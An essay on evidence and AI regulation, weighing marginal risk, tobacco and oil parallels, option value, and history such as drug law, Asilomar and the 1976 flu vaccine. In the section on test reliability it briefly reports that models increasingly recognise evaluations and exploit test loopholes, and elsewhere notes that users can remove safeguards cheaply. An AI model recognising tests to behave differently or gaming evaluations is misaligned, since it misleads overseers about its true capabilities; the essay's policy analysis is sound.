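Suppose researchers ask 200 people with no training in biology to write a correct plan for one difficult step in making a pathogen. Half can use only a search engine, and the other half can also use a model. If 10 people in the first group and 25 in the second succeed, the model adds 15 successes per hundred people. An observer who looked only at the second group would credit the model with all 25, although about ten of them would have succeeded without it.

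That result measures only part of the risk. Suppose ten people a year want to carry out an attack that would kill 100,000, and 1 in 1,000 of those with a correct plan would succeed. With a search engine, one of the ten would have a correct plan, and the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. With the model, an average of 2.5 would have one, and the expected toll would be 250. The marginal risk is 150 expected deaths a year. But if the laboratory work is so hard that only 1 in 100,000 would succeed, the marginal risk is 1.5 expected deaths a year, even though the test result is the same. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to judge how far such material barriers still stop people.

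The choice of comparison can also hide a risk. Suppose 10 people in a hundred succeed at first, and each new model adds five. After four releases, 30 succeed, but a regulator who compares each model only with the last one never sees an increase above five. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues ask whether models create risks beyond the levels society "is accustomed to" from earlier technologies, but people may become accustomed to last year's model too. Comparing a model with its predecessor makes sense when deciding whether to release the new one, if the old one is already available to everybody. When deciding whether AI needs regulation at all, policymakers should compare the risk with what it was before these models existed.

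Casado defines marginal risk differently, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. By that definition, the model in the example might pose no marginal risk even though it makes people two and a half times as likely to succeed, because they could already look up dangerous biology. His definition also cannot help a legislature decide whether it needs a new policy, since a risk counts as marginal only if it requires one.

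His example of a real marginal risk is the internet worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The California report describes the history of the first one, which is a problem for the argument for waiting. Academics were already warning in 1976 that most operating systems were so complex that they were very hard to secure. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student released a worm, apparently to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. Policymakers responded to individual incidents, and by the time the internet had become a commercial network, its insecure design was hard to change. The observed harm was good evidence, but acting would have been easier before it occurred.

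### Whether evidence has to be of harm

Lofgren looked for evidence of mass casualties, whereas the California report also accepts modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

A defender of the stricter standard can answer that nuclear weapons are an easy case. Physicists can calculate the force of an explosion from a well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of what people will do with a language model. Bommasani and colleagues give the immaturity of AI science as their reason for accepting many kinds of evidence. A sceptic could instead argue that immature science is a reason for a stricter standard. Medicine often requires randomized trials because treatments that ought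 to work in theory sometimes fail in patients.

The sceptic's lesson is sound when people can safely wait for better evidence. But if the danger is an engineered epidemic, the observed harm would be the epidemic itself. As Transformer put it, ideally nobody will ever have evidence of such catastrophes happening in the wild. Predictions can also lead people to evidence they would otherwise miss. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how early studies of the ozone layer and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and how these predictions motivated scientists to look for it.

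A measurement of marginal risk would also count as evidence, so people who argue for waiting do not have to demand a catastrophe. Researchers can compare a model with a search engine without anyone getting hurt. The 2024 statement explicitly recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities in the laboratory. Most of the academic disagreement is therefore about whether today's tests are good enough to count as measurements.

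### How far to trust the tests

By June 2025, when the California report appeared, developers had published some worrying results. The report notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and that OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed.

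None of this measures marginal risk. A model that beats virologists at answering questions may still be of little use to a novice doing lab work. Anthropic said it could not rule something out, which is a reason for caution but weaker than a finding. In the same report, Bommasani and colleagues call current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc". They add that the field has no common standards for measuring how much AI augments human abilities, which the comparison with a search engine requires.

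The 2026 international report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real use. Bengio and colleagues say that tests often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness because they leave out the complications of real tasks. Tests could also miss dangerous abilities, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test.

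These faults weaken some results more than others. If a test shows that a model helped novices, the ability exists. A reassuring result deserves less trust, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions or the model may have recognized the test. So a good test can justify closer inspection or a filter on dangerous answers, but it can't yet supply the figures for a full cost-benefit analysis of a ban.

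Historical comparisons are even less informative about how likely a harm is. The warnings proved right in all three of the California report's main cases, which are early internet security, tobacco and fossil fuels. Casado chose two cases in which he thinks the warnings proved wrong. Neither selection shows how often warnings about new technology come true. Past cases are more useful for showing how companies behave when they know more about a danger than the public does.

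### Why the evidence may be skewed

Casper and colleagues argue that governments that rely on existing evidence will systematically neglect certain dangers because of who produces the evidence and how. One problem is that developers have become much more selective since 2020 about what they publish. Before then, outsiders could obtain the code and methods behind most leading AI systems.

Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns businesses about engineers who email supervisors about possible design flaws, because the emails may later implicate the company in court. A developer that follows such advice will keep fewer records of its staff's concerns. This is a problem for relying on liability instead of oversight, since the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a company from writing down what a court would need to know.

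Some effects are also hard to measure. AI researchers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standardized tests for comparing models. According to one study that Casper and colleagues cite, scores on many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability, so a higher score might mean that the model had become more capable but no safer. Researchers also tend to test for the problems they know. A Western team may look for racial and gender bias but overlook caste discrimination, which an Indian user would notice.

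The record of past harms cannot include unprecedented ones. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made the engineers more willing to neglect warnings. A new technology usually produces evidence of its benefits from its first day in use, but there is no evidence of a rare disaster until it happens.

The critics worry most about industry funding. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, reports a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty, and 97 percent of those working on ethics, had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. She also cites a finding that papers written entirely by industry researchers are about 73 percent more likely to be highly cited than those written entirely by academics.

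These figures measure how close the ties are, not whether they changed anyone's results. Industry papers may attract more citations partly because companies can afford larger experiments. Hiscott's better evidence comes from other fields, where studies have found that industry-funded research is more likely to reach conclusions that favor the industry. The same is probably true of AI research.

Other pressures can make the danger look greater than it is. Casado complains about well-funded organizations that campaign on existential risk, and a company may exaggerate the power of its product to impress investors. Even if the evidence understates the danger overall, nobody can tell by how much. The critique is therefore a good reason to look for the missing evidence, but it cannot show that a particular danger is large. Casper and colleagues similarly allow that limited understanding can be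 a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, but they argue that it is a reason to hurry with rules that make developers test and report.

### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the identifying words removed and ask readers to guess which came from the debate about AI. The speakers all say that the evidence does not yet justify action. The first quotation comes from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and another from Fred Singer's argument against action on climate change in 1990. The one about AI comes from the letter that Lofgren and her colleagues sent to Newsom in 2024.

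Tobacco companies made such statements even though they knew smoking was harmful. According to the California report, a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a death rate 52 percent higher than others, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they supported research organizations that would call for more studies. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first regulation, in 1966, required only a line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous". In 1998 the largest companies agreed to a settlement estimated to cost them $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

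The oil industry also knew more than it admitted. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Scientists at ExxonMobil later modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. Yet in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer told its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

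The three arguments are worded similarly but are not equally bad. The doctor's demand for more evidence was unreasonable in 1965 because researchers had already documented the deaths. In 2024 nobody had documented mass casualties from an AI-assisted weapon, so Lofgren was right that evidence of that harm was scarce. Readers need the evidence in each case to judge the arguments, and the quiz omits it. Fossil fuels are a closer parallel because scientists predicted much of the damage before they could detect it, but those scientists could base their predictions on atmospheric physics.

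The companies have behaved differently too. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled warming while the company publicly called such projections speculative, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of their own worrying test results. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies. Hiscott also concedes that the analogy has limits because some AI leaders emphasize the dangers, though she offers the cynical explanation that they want regulators to depend on them for guidance. That may be true of some, but anyone who treats both silence and candour as signs of bad faith will reach the same conclusion whatever the companies disclose.

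Besides showing that a good argument can be misused, the comparison shows that in both industries the companies asking for more evidence already held much of it. Outsiders lacked the data to meet the demand, which would have been a problem even if every executive had been sincere. AI developers similarly know the most about their models' capabilities and test results. Anyone who demands evidence about those models should therefore support ways for outsiders to get it, and say what finding would justify action. Transformer's writer proposed much of this after reading the 2024 statement, arguing that people serious about evidence-based regulation should name concrete triggers.

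Lofgren passes part of the test, because she welcomed the reporting requirements in SB 1047 while opposing its restrictions. The 2024 academic statement also passes in part. It calls for more transparency and a plan linking capabilities to responses, but does not specify which capabilities should trigger which response. Casado does worse, because his essay calls for thorough research on marginal risk, but he proposes no duty to disclose anything and names no result that would change his mind.

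S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay, later broke with the company. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, he called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because drug regulators demand such proof from the seller, which makes patients safer.

Casper and colleagues also accuse some of the academics of hiding their interests. Five of the seventeen, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI firms, had undisclosed ties to companies. In October 2024 the group added a note saying that several members had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies. Readers of a political statement deserve to know about financial interests, even though such an interest does not make an argument wrong. The *Science* article does list such ties.

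In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to US federal agencies. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society organizations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts deeply with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic.

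A count of citations is weak support for that suspicion because it doesn't measure the quality of the sources, and a company that opposes a rule may reasonably think the rule's supporters should supply the evidence. Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other groups did, but found no reliable difference, which fits badly with the tobacco comparison. They found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, by overwhelming them with technical information. Companies can also influence policy in ways the comments would not reveal, such as lobbying.

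### The evidence dilemma

Writers on both sides of this dispute helped produce the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group for the 2026 edition, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" that governments face when AI improves faster than researchers can study its effects, but it makes no policy recommendations.

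The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 and quoted in the California report, warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. It also warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make protection impossible if AI capabilities suddenly leapt ahead.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues strengthen their warning about acting early, saying that a premature measure may be harmful as well as ineffective, and may become entrenched. They also now say that waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to serious harm, and their definition of the dilemma no longer mentions a sudden leap in AI capabilities. With these changes, they concede more to opponents of early rules, who have long said that bad regulation is hard to remove. But they also make waiting harder to defend, because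 the gap between capabilities and evidence can lead to harm even if AI improves steadily.

Bengio and colleagues also say that the evidence is uneven. It is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity risks, but researchers still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities. A legislator who requires observed harm before regulating can therefore regulate sexual deepfakes today. The dilemma remains for an AI-assisted epidemic, because conclusive data would come too late.

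Besides restricting AI or waiting, governments can require the tests and reports that would supply the missing evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by AI researchers from around the world, says that policymakers can greatly assist research by getting frontier developers to be more transparent and to report more. Casper and colleagues and the *Science* article had made similar proposals the year before, so agreement on this approach now extends well beyond the supporters of SB 1047.

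Producing evidence is itself a burden that needs to be justified. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) addresses this problem for the European Union's AI Act, which has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The paper argues that evaluations should give regulators meaningful information about risk without placing an excessive burden on providers. A test whose result would not change anyone's decision fails that standard, even if it is inexpensive.

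Migineishvili and colleagues found that US state committees treated AI as unavoidable and hardly considered slowing or refusing it. They describe an alternative approach of asking what evidence of benefits justifies AI's spread. As evidence of benefits, Casado cites cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. But if critics have to measure the marginal risk of a model, its supporters should have to measure the marginal benefit, such as how many more patients doctors diagnose correctly with the model than with the tools they already had. Asking this of every new chatbot before launch would be excessive, but it is fair to ask it of a company that opposes a restriction because of the benefits people would lose.

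## The costs of acting early and of waiting

A government that waits for better evidence about a technology will usually get some, but by then the technology may be much harder to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him as saying that control has become "costly and slow" by the time the effects are plain.

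### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge gives the car as one example. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution that millions of cars would cause. By the time a scientist traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, the city already depended on driving.

Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why a technology is easier to control before its effects are known. Those effects depend on what people build with it and how they change their habits around it, so at first much of the evidence does not exist. Later, the companies that sell it and the customers who rely on it have reasons to resist control. A hospital that lets an AI agent summarize records on one ward can easily give the job back to its doctors, but after five years of using the agent everywhere, it may have nobody who knows the old procedure.

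Taken literally, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology well. Parson thinks experience since the 1970s refutes this. Regulators have done well where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits pollutants whose effects chemists already understand. They have also done well with airliners and nuclear power stations, where nobody could reliably calculate the chance of a disaster, but a few skilled organizations ran the systems and built in several layers of protection. Regulators had more trouble when a product caused harm in a way nobody had known about, as when chemists found that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. They also struggled when the danger depended mainly on how people chose to use a product, as with smartphones.

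Parson puts AI in a further group of difficult cases, in which one name covers so many activities that a single rule will probably cover some it shouldn't. Specific hazards are easier to classify. Hiring software discriminates in ways that courts have dealt with for decades. Doctors know how epidemics spread, but not how much an AI model would help an attacker cause one. Only a few companies train the most capable models, which makes early control easier, as it did with nuclear power. Control becomes much harder once anyone can download a comparable model.

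According to *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), one common response to the dilemma is to keep a technology flexible so that people can correct it later. A government that did this would only have to stop developers and users from taking steps they could not reverse, and would not have to predict the harm.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have worked out the value of avoiding irreversible steps. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. If the government preserves the land, it can still develop it later, but if it builds there, it cannot restore the wilderness. Preservation therefore has an extra value whenever the government expects to learn something useful in the meantime. Claude Henry independently reached a similar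 result that year. The OECD defines this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment.

A developer cannot take back an AI model's weights after publishing them. Suppose publication would bring $10 million of benefits a year for two years, but the model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case publication would also cause $150 million of harm. Publishing now is worth $20 million minus $15 million, or $5 million on average. Suppose also that researchers will know within a year whether the model is dangerous. A developer that waits can publish only if the model is safe, which is worth 90 percent of the second year's $10 million, or $9 million. Waiting is therefore worth $4 million more on average, even though publishing now has a positive expected value.

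The result depends on the researchers learning more while they wait. If they would know no more in a year than they do today, waiting would only lose the first year's benefits. The result also depends on the step being irreversible. A developer that ran the model on its own computers could start at once and shut it down if the news was bad. The argument does not require pessimism or a dislike of risk, and unlike maximin it uses the probabilities.

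The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that the irreversible step comes earlier, when a developer trains a dangerous model. Thieves might copy the model before anyone tests it, and users can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. The risk of theft is a good reason to require security before training starts. But a developer can delete a trained model that nobody has stolen, so training is easier to reverse than publication.

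Rules can be hard to reverse too. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, for example when companies buy equipment that has only one use. A developer that builds a secure testing laboratory to comply with a law will not get its money back if the legislature repeals the law. The developer may lobby to keep the law, because new competitors would have to build laboratories as well. Option value also gives a legislature a reason to postpone rules that it could not easily repeal.

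The arguments for acting early and for waiting are not always equally strong. The case for acting early is stronger when the law is a testing requirement that a legislature can set to expire and the possible harm is an epidemic, which nobody can end on a set date. The case for waiting is stronger when a law would make every developer redesign its products around one technical standard, because that is harder to undo and people would not recover the benefits they lost in the meantime.

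### When early review is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a government can review a group of AI models now at a cost of *c*. There is a probability *p* that the models will otherwise cause a harm of size *H*, and early review would prevent a share *e* of that harm. The government could instead wait for a warning, such as a near miss, and pay for the review only then. By that time the review would prevent a smaller share, *e′*. Assume for now that a warning always comes if the danger is real, and never comes otherwise. The expected cost of each policy, including the harm it fails to prevent, is:

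- for early review, *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*;
- for waiting, *p*[*c* + (1 − *e′*)*H*].

Early review wastes *c* if the danger is not real, and prevents an extra (*e* − *e′*)*H* of harm if it is. It is the better policy when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *c*/((*e* − *e′*)*H*).

Suppose a review costs $100 million and the harm would cost $100 billion. Early review would prevent half of the harm, and late review would prevent 30 percent. Early review would therefore prevent $20 billion more harm than late review. Its $100 million cost is 1/200 of that amount, so early review is better if the chance of harm is above about 0.5 percent.

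| Chance of harm | Expected cost of early review | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 26.0 | 35.1 |

A legislature that uses the formula only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold. But the threshold is sensitive to the other figures. It would rise to about 4.8 percent if the harm were $10 billion instead of $100 billion, or if early review prevented only two percentage points more of the harm than late review.

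If late review works as well as early review, waiting is always better, because the government gets the same protection and takes on the burden of review only when it needs to. Thierer's case for permissionless innovation relies on an assumption close to this one, which is plausible for a chatbot's minor errors. But a government that starts reviewing models after the first infections in an engineered epidemic may prevent very little harm.

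*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in tightly connected systems, good information about a risk may arrive only when intervention has become more expensive or less effective. For instance, a fault in an AI system that helps run a power grid could quickly affect the hospitals that depend on the grid. The paper therefore suggests that regulators might amend safety standards based on interim test results, without waiting for a study that establishes the exact probability of harm.

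Assuming that a warning always comes favors waiting. Suppose instead that only half of real dangers produce a timely warning, and that review after a warning works as well as early review. Waiting then prevents a quarter of the expected harm while early review prevents half, and the threshold is about 0.4 percent. So a government can have good reason to act early even if it could respond perfectly well to any warning it received. False warnings also weaken the case for waiting, though less, because a government that reacts to them pays for some unnecessary reviews anyway.

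### What review teaches and what delay costs

Review also produces information, which the calculation has so far left out. Suppose the government can buy a cheaper programme of testing and reporting for 0.1 units, or $10 million. The programme prevents no harm directly, but it teaches officials enough for a late review to prevent 45 percent of the harm instead of 30. It is better than waiting if the chance of harm is above about 0.07 percent, and better than full early review unless the chance is above about 1.8 percent. At 0.5 percent, the programme has an expected cost of about 2.9 units, compared with 3.5 for either early review or waiting.

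How much a government can learn also depends on where the evidence comes from. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting (for example, outside researchers study an existing model) from learning by doing (for example, a company gives the model to more users and watches what happens). Learning by waiting delays the benefits, while learning by doing is dangerous if the company cannot scale back afterward.

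They consider a company that is more willing to take risks than society is, and that knows at least as much as the regulator. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on how fast the company may expand the technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company can go as slowly as it likes, so it can still respond to bad news that only it has seen. A slower pace also leaves it the option of stopping. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the policy halfway through. But the proof assumes that the regulator can work out the best pace from its own information, which is the hard part for frontier AI.

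Other economists favour expanding in stages. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that a society that can learn about the risks should adopt a technology gradually. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) would have a regulator either release a system immediately or first test it in a sandbox, a controlled setting with limited use, and then release or withdraw it based on the results. They prefer this to taxing developers for the risk, because developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are and a regulator cannot see what each of them believes. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that a sandbox's limits should change only when the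 regulator's confidence in the technology's safety changes.

Review requires spending on inspectors' salaries, and people also lose the technology's benefits during any delay. Suppose the models in the worked example would bring 12 units of benefit a year. A two-month delay would raise the total loss from review from 1 unit to 3, and the threshold to about 1.5 percent. For a one-year moratorium that prevented the same share of the harm, the total loss would be 13 units and the threshold about 6 percent.

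Restricting one technology can also keep people using a worse one. Parson compares nuclear power with coal. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterward and will probably kill some 4,000 more through cancer, whereas pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. On these figures, the United States could have replaced its coal plants with reactors, suffered three accidents like Chernobyl every year, and still saved lives. The comparison leaves out the evacuated towns and the unsolved problem of nuclear waste, but any estimate of the harm done by stricter nuclear rules should include the deaths from coal.

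The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a developer that must keep the monthly chance of losing control of its AI below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule. In his main scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling if nobody did any safety research. Reducing it to the ceiling would mean halving it about 5.8 times. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay. Because 17 months is about 57 percent of 30, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research turned out to be much less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

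Gan finds a policy under which a developer does the safety research first and then repeats the original development path. Computing power grows so fast in his scenario that a developer starting a year late can do with an eighth of its computers the research that would have taken half of them a year earlier. If safety research is barely productive enough for this policy to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. These figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The scenario is more useful for showing that a pause can fail. Existing models still pose a risk during a pause, so a developer that stops improving its models but does no safety research gains little protection from pausing.

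### US drug law after two disasters

The history of drug regulation provides estimates of both costs. In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A short animal test would have cost Massengill very little and prevented nearly all the deaths, so by the formula even a tiny chance of poisoning would have justified the test.

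That law worked in 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had no evidence that the drug caused birth defects, but she thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. It injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but American officials counted only 17 cases at home. Kelsey's review prevented harm that nobody had documented when the review began. However, she learned of that harm because other countries had allowed the drug. If every regulator had held it back, someone would have had to discover the danger another way, perhaps through tests on pregnant animals.

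Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs work and the FDA to approve each one before it was sold. Previously, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not object in time. The disaster created support for a stricter law, but much of that law dealt with a different problem. Proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

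In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the new requirements cost. He found that companies had introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He blamed the law for most of the fall, and found little sign that it had kept many ineffective drugs off the market. He estimated that the law hurt consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines would have.

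Other economists doubted that the law caused the whole decline, because introductions had begun to fall before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was less strict. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. American regulation probably explains a good part of the difference, but something else was making new drugs harder to find in both countries.

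A later change in the law allowed economists to estimate both the benefits and the harm of faster approval. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster decisions saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The benefits of faster review therefore far outweighed the harm, although this does not show that patients would be better off with no review. Much of the earlier delay had come from a shortage of staff, so hiring more reviewers could shorten it without abandoning the tests.

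For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to require reviews and then hire too few people to carry them out. A two-month review is short compared with the years that drug trials take, but it is a much larger part of a frontier model's useful life than of a medicine's. Developers often replace a frontier model within a year, whereas a medicine may stay in use for decades.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

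Biologists restricted their own research in the 1970s before it had harmed anyone. They had learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend the most worrying experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more strictly the laboratory had to contain it, and scientists were to postpone the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the research it funded.

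The restrictions also gave scientists time and a reason to test their fears. In a high-security laboratory, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its rules within about three years, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Nobody has recorded an epidemic from this research.

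The biologists did not know the formula's probability of harm, but they kept the burden of their precautions low. The general pause lasted about seven months. A biotechnology industry still developed, and in 1982 American patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria. Some scientists lost more time because the NIH kept the strictest limits on their experiments for longer. Any delay to new medicines would also add to the burden.

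Parson points out that the outcome could mean the biologists assessed the danger correctly, or that they took a terrible gamble and were lucky. The mouse experiments and the many laboratories that later worked under looser rules make luck a less likely explanation for ordinary experiments, but they are much weaker evidence about rare experiments with dangerous microbes. If the danger was always small, the restrictions probably prevented little harm, though they may still have been a sensible precaution given what people knew in 1974.

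This could be harder to repeat with frontier AI. The NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding, and the biologists belonged to a small community whose members knew one another. AI developers raise their money privately and compete for customers. A company that paused alone might lose business to a rival, which is a reason for a legal requirement but also a reason to expect companies to oppose one. Relaxing the rules was easy partly because the NIH could revise its own guidelines, whereas a legislature that writes technical details into a statute has to pass another law to change them.

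### Counting the false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that governments regulate imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner (2013) tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report. The chapter develops their earlier work in *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts, found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and compared each one with the scientific evidence. Only four were genuine false alarms, meaning that a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists had since become highly confident that the risk did not exist.

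| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the supposed danger | 11 |
| The critic considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk meant increasing another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Acid rain was among the real risks. Critics had dismissed it, but a US government programme found damage to high-altitude spruce forests. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened many parents. Hansen and Tickner did not count this scare as a regulatory error because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

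The unsettled cases make the result of four false alarms in 88 cases less clear than it appears. Among the 64 cases that Hansen and Tickner called real, unsettled or false, the share of false alarms would be 6 percent if every unsettled danger proved real, but could be as high as 56 percent if every one proved imaginary. The definition of a false alarm also leaves out rules that were far too strict for a real but minor risk, which many critics complain about. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their classification involves judgment and that other researchers might get different numbers.

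A bigger limitation of the method is that the 88 cases came mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, not from a list of all precautionary rules. The study therefore shows that those critics were often wrong about their own examples, but it cannot show how often precautionary rules prove unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner go further and say that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. Supporting that claim would require counting both kinds of error in the same set of warnings.

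In one of the four genuine false alarms, a reasonable decision turned out badly. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. No epidemic came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of reports of a rare nerve disease among them. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases, including six deaths. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

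The influenza pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of that economic loss, spending $135 million on it in 1976 was worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above about 4 percent, even without counting the lives saved. Officials had good reason to think the probability was higher.

One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. That would have left open whether to take the irreversible step of injecting people. The committee's leaders thought that waiting would prevent much less of the harm because distribution would take too long, as it had in 1957, when only about a quarter of the doses reached people before the major outbreaks. They may have been right, but they never properly debated the suggestion at the committee's meeting.

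The other three genuine cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on treating food with radiation, and a US decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did little damage the following year. Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly, but the two food cases count against this. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. Congress required the saccharin label in 1977 and dropped it only in 2000. Hansen and Tickner also note that American rule-making has become slower and more rigid since the 1970s, which makes mistaken rules last longer and delays the response to warnings that prove right.

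Regulators did better with nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism but can form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, rather than banning nitrites. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing substances. The limited rule reduced the cancer risk without bringing back the danger of botulism, though critics called the whole affair a needless scare.

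### How memorable cases mislead

Everyone who argues from history selects cases. People remember Elixir Sulfanilamide because it had more than 100 identifiable victims, but nobody can name the patients who died while a useful drug awaited approval. The European Environment Agency's first collection of case studies, in 2001, consisted entirely of warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none that they thought suitable. Critics of precaution collect cases in which the feared harm never occurred.

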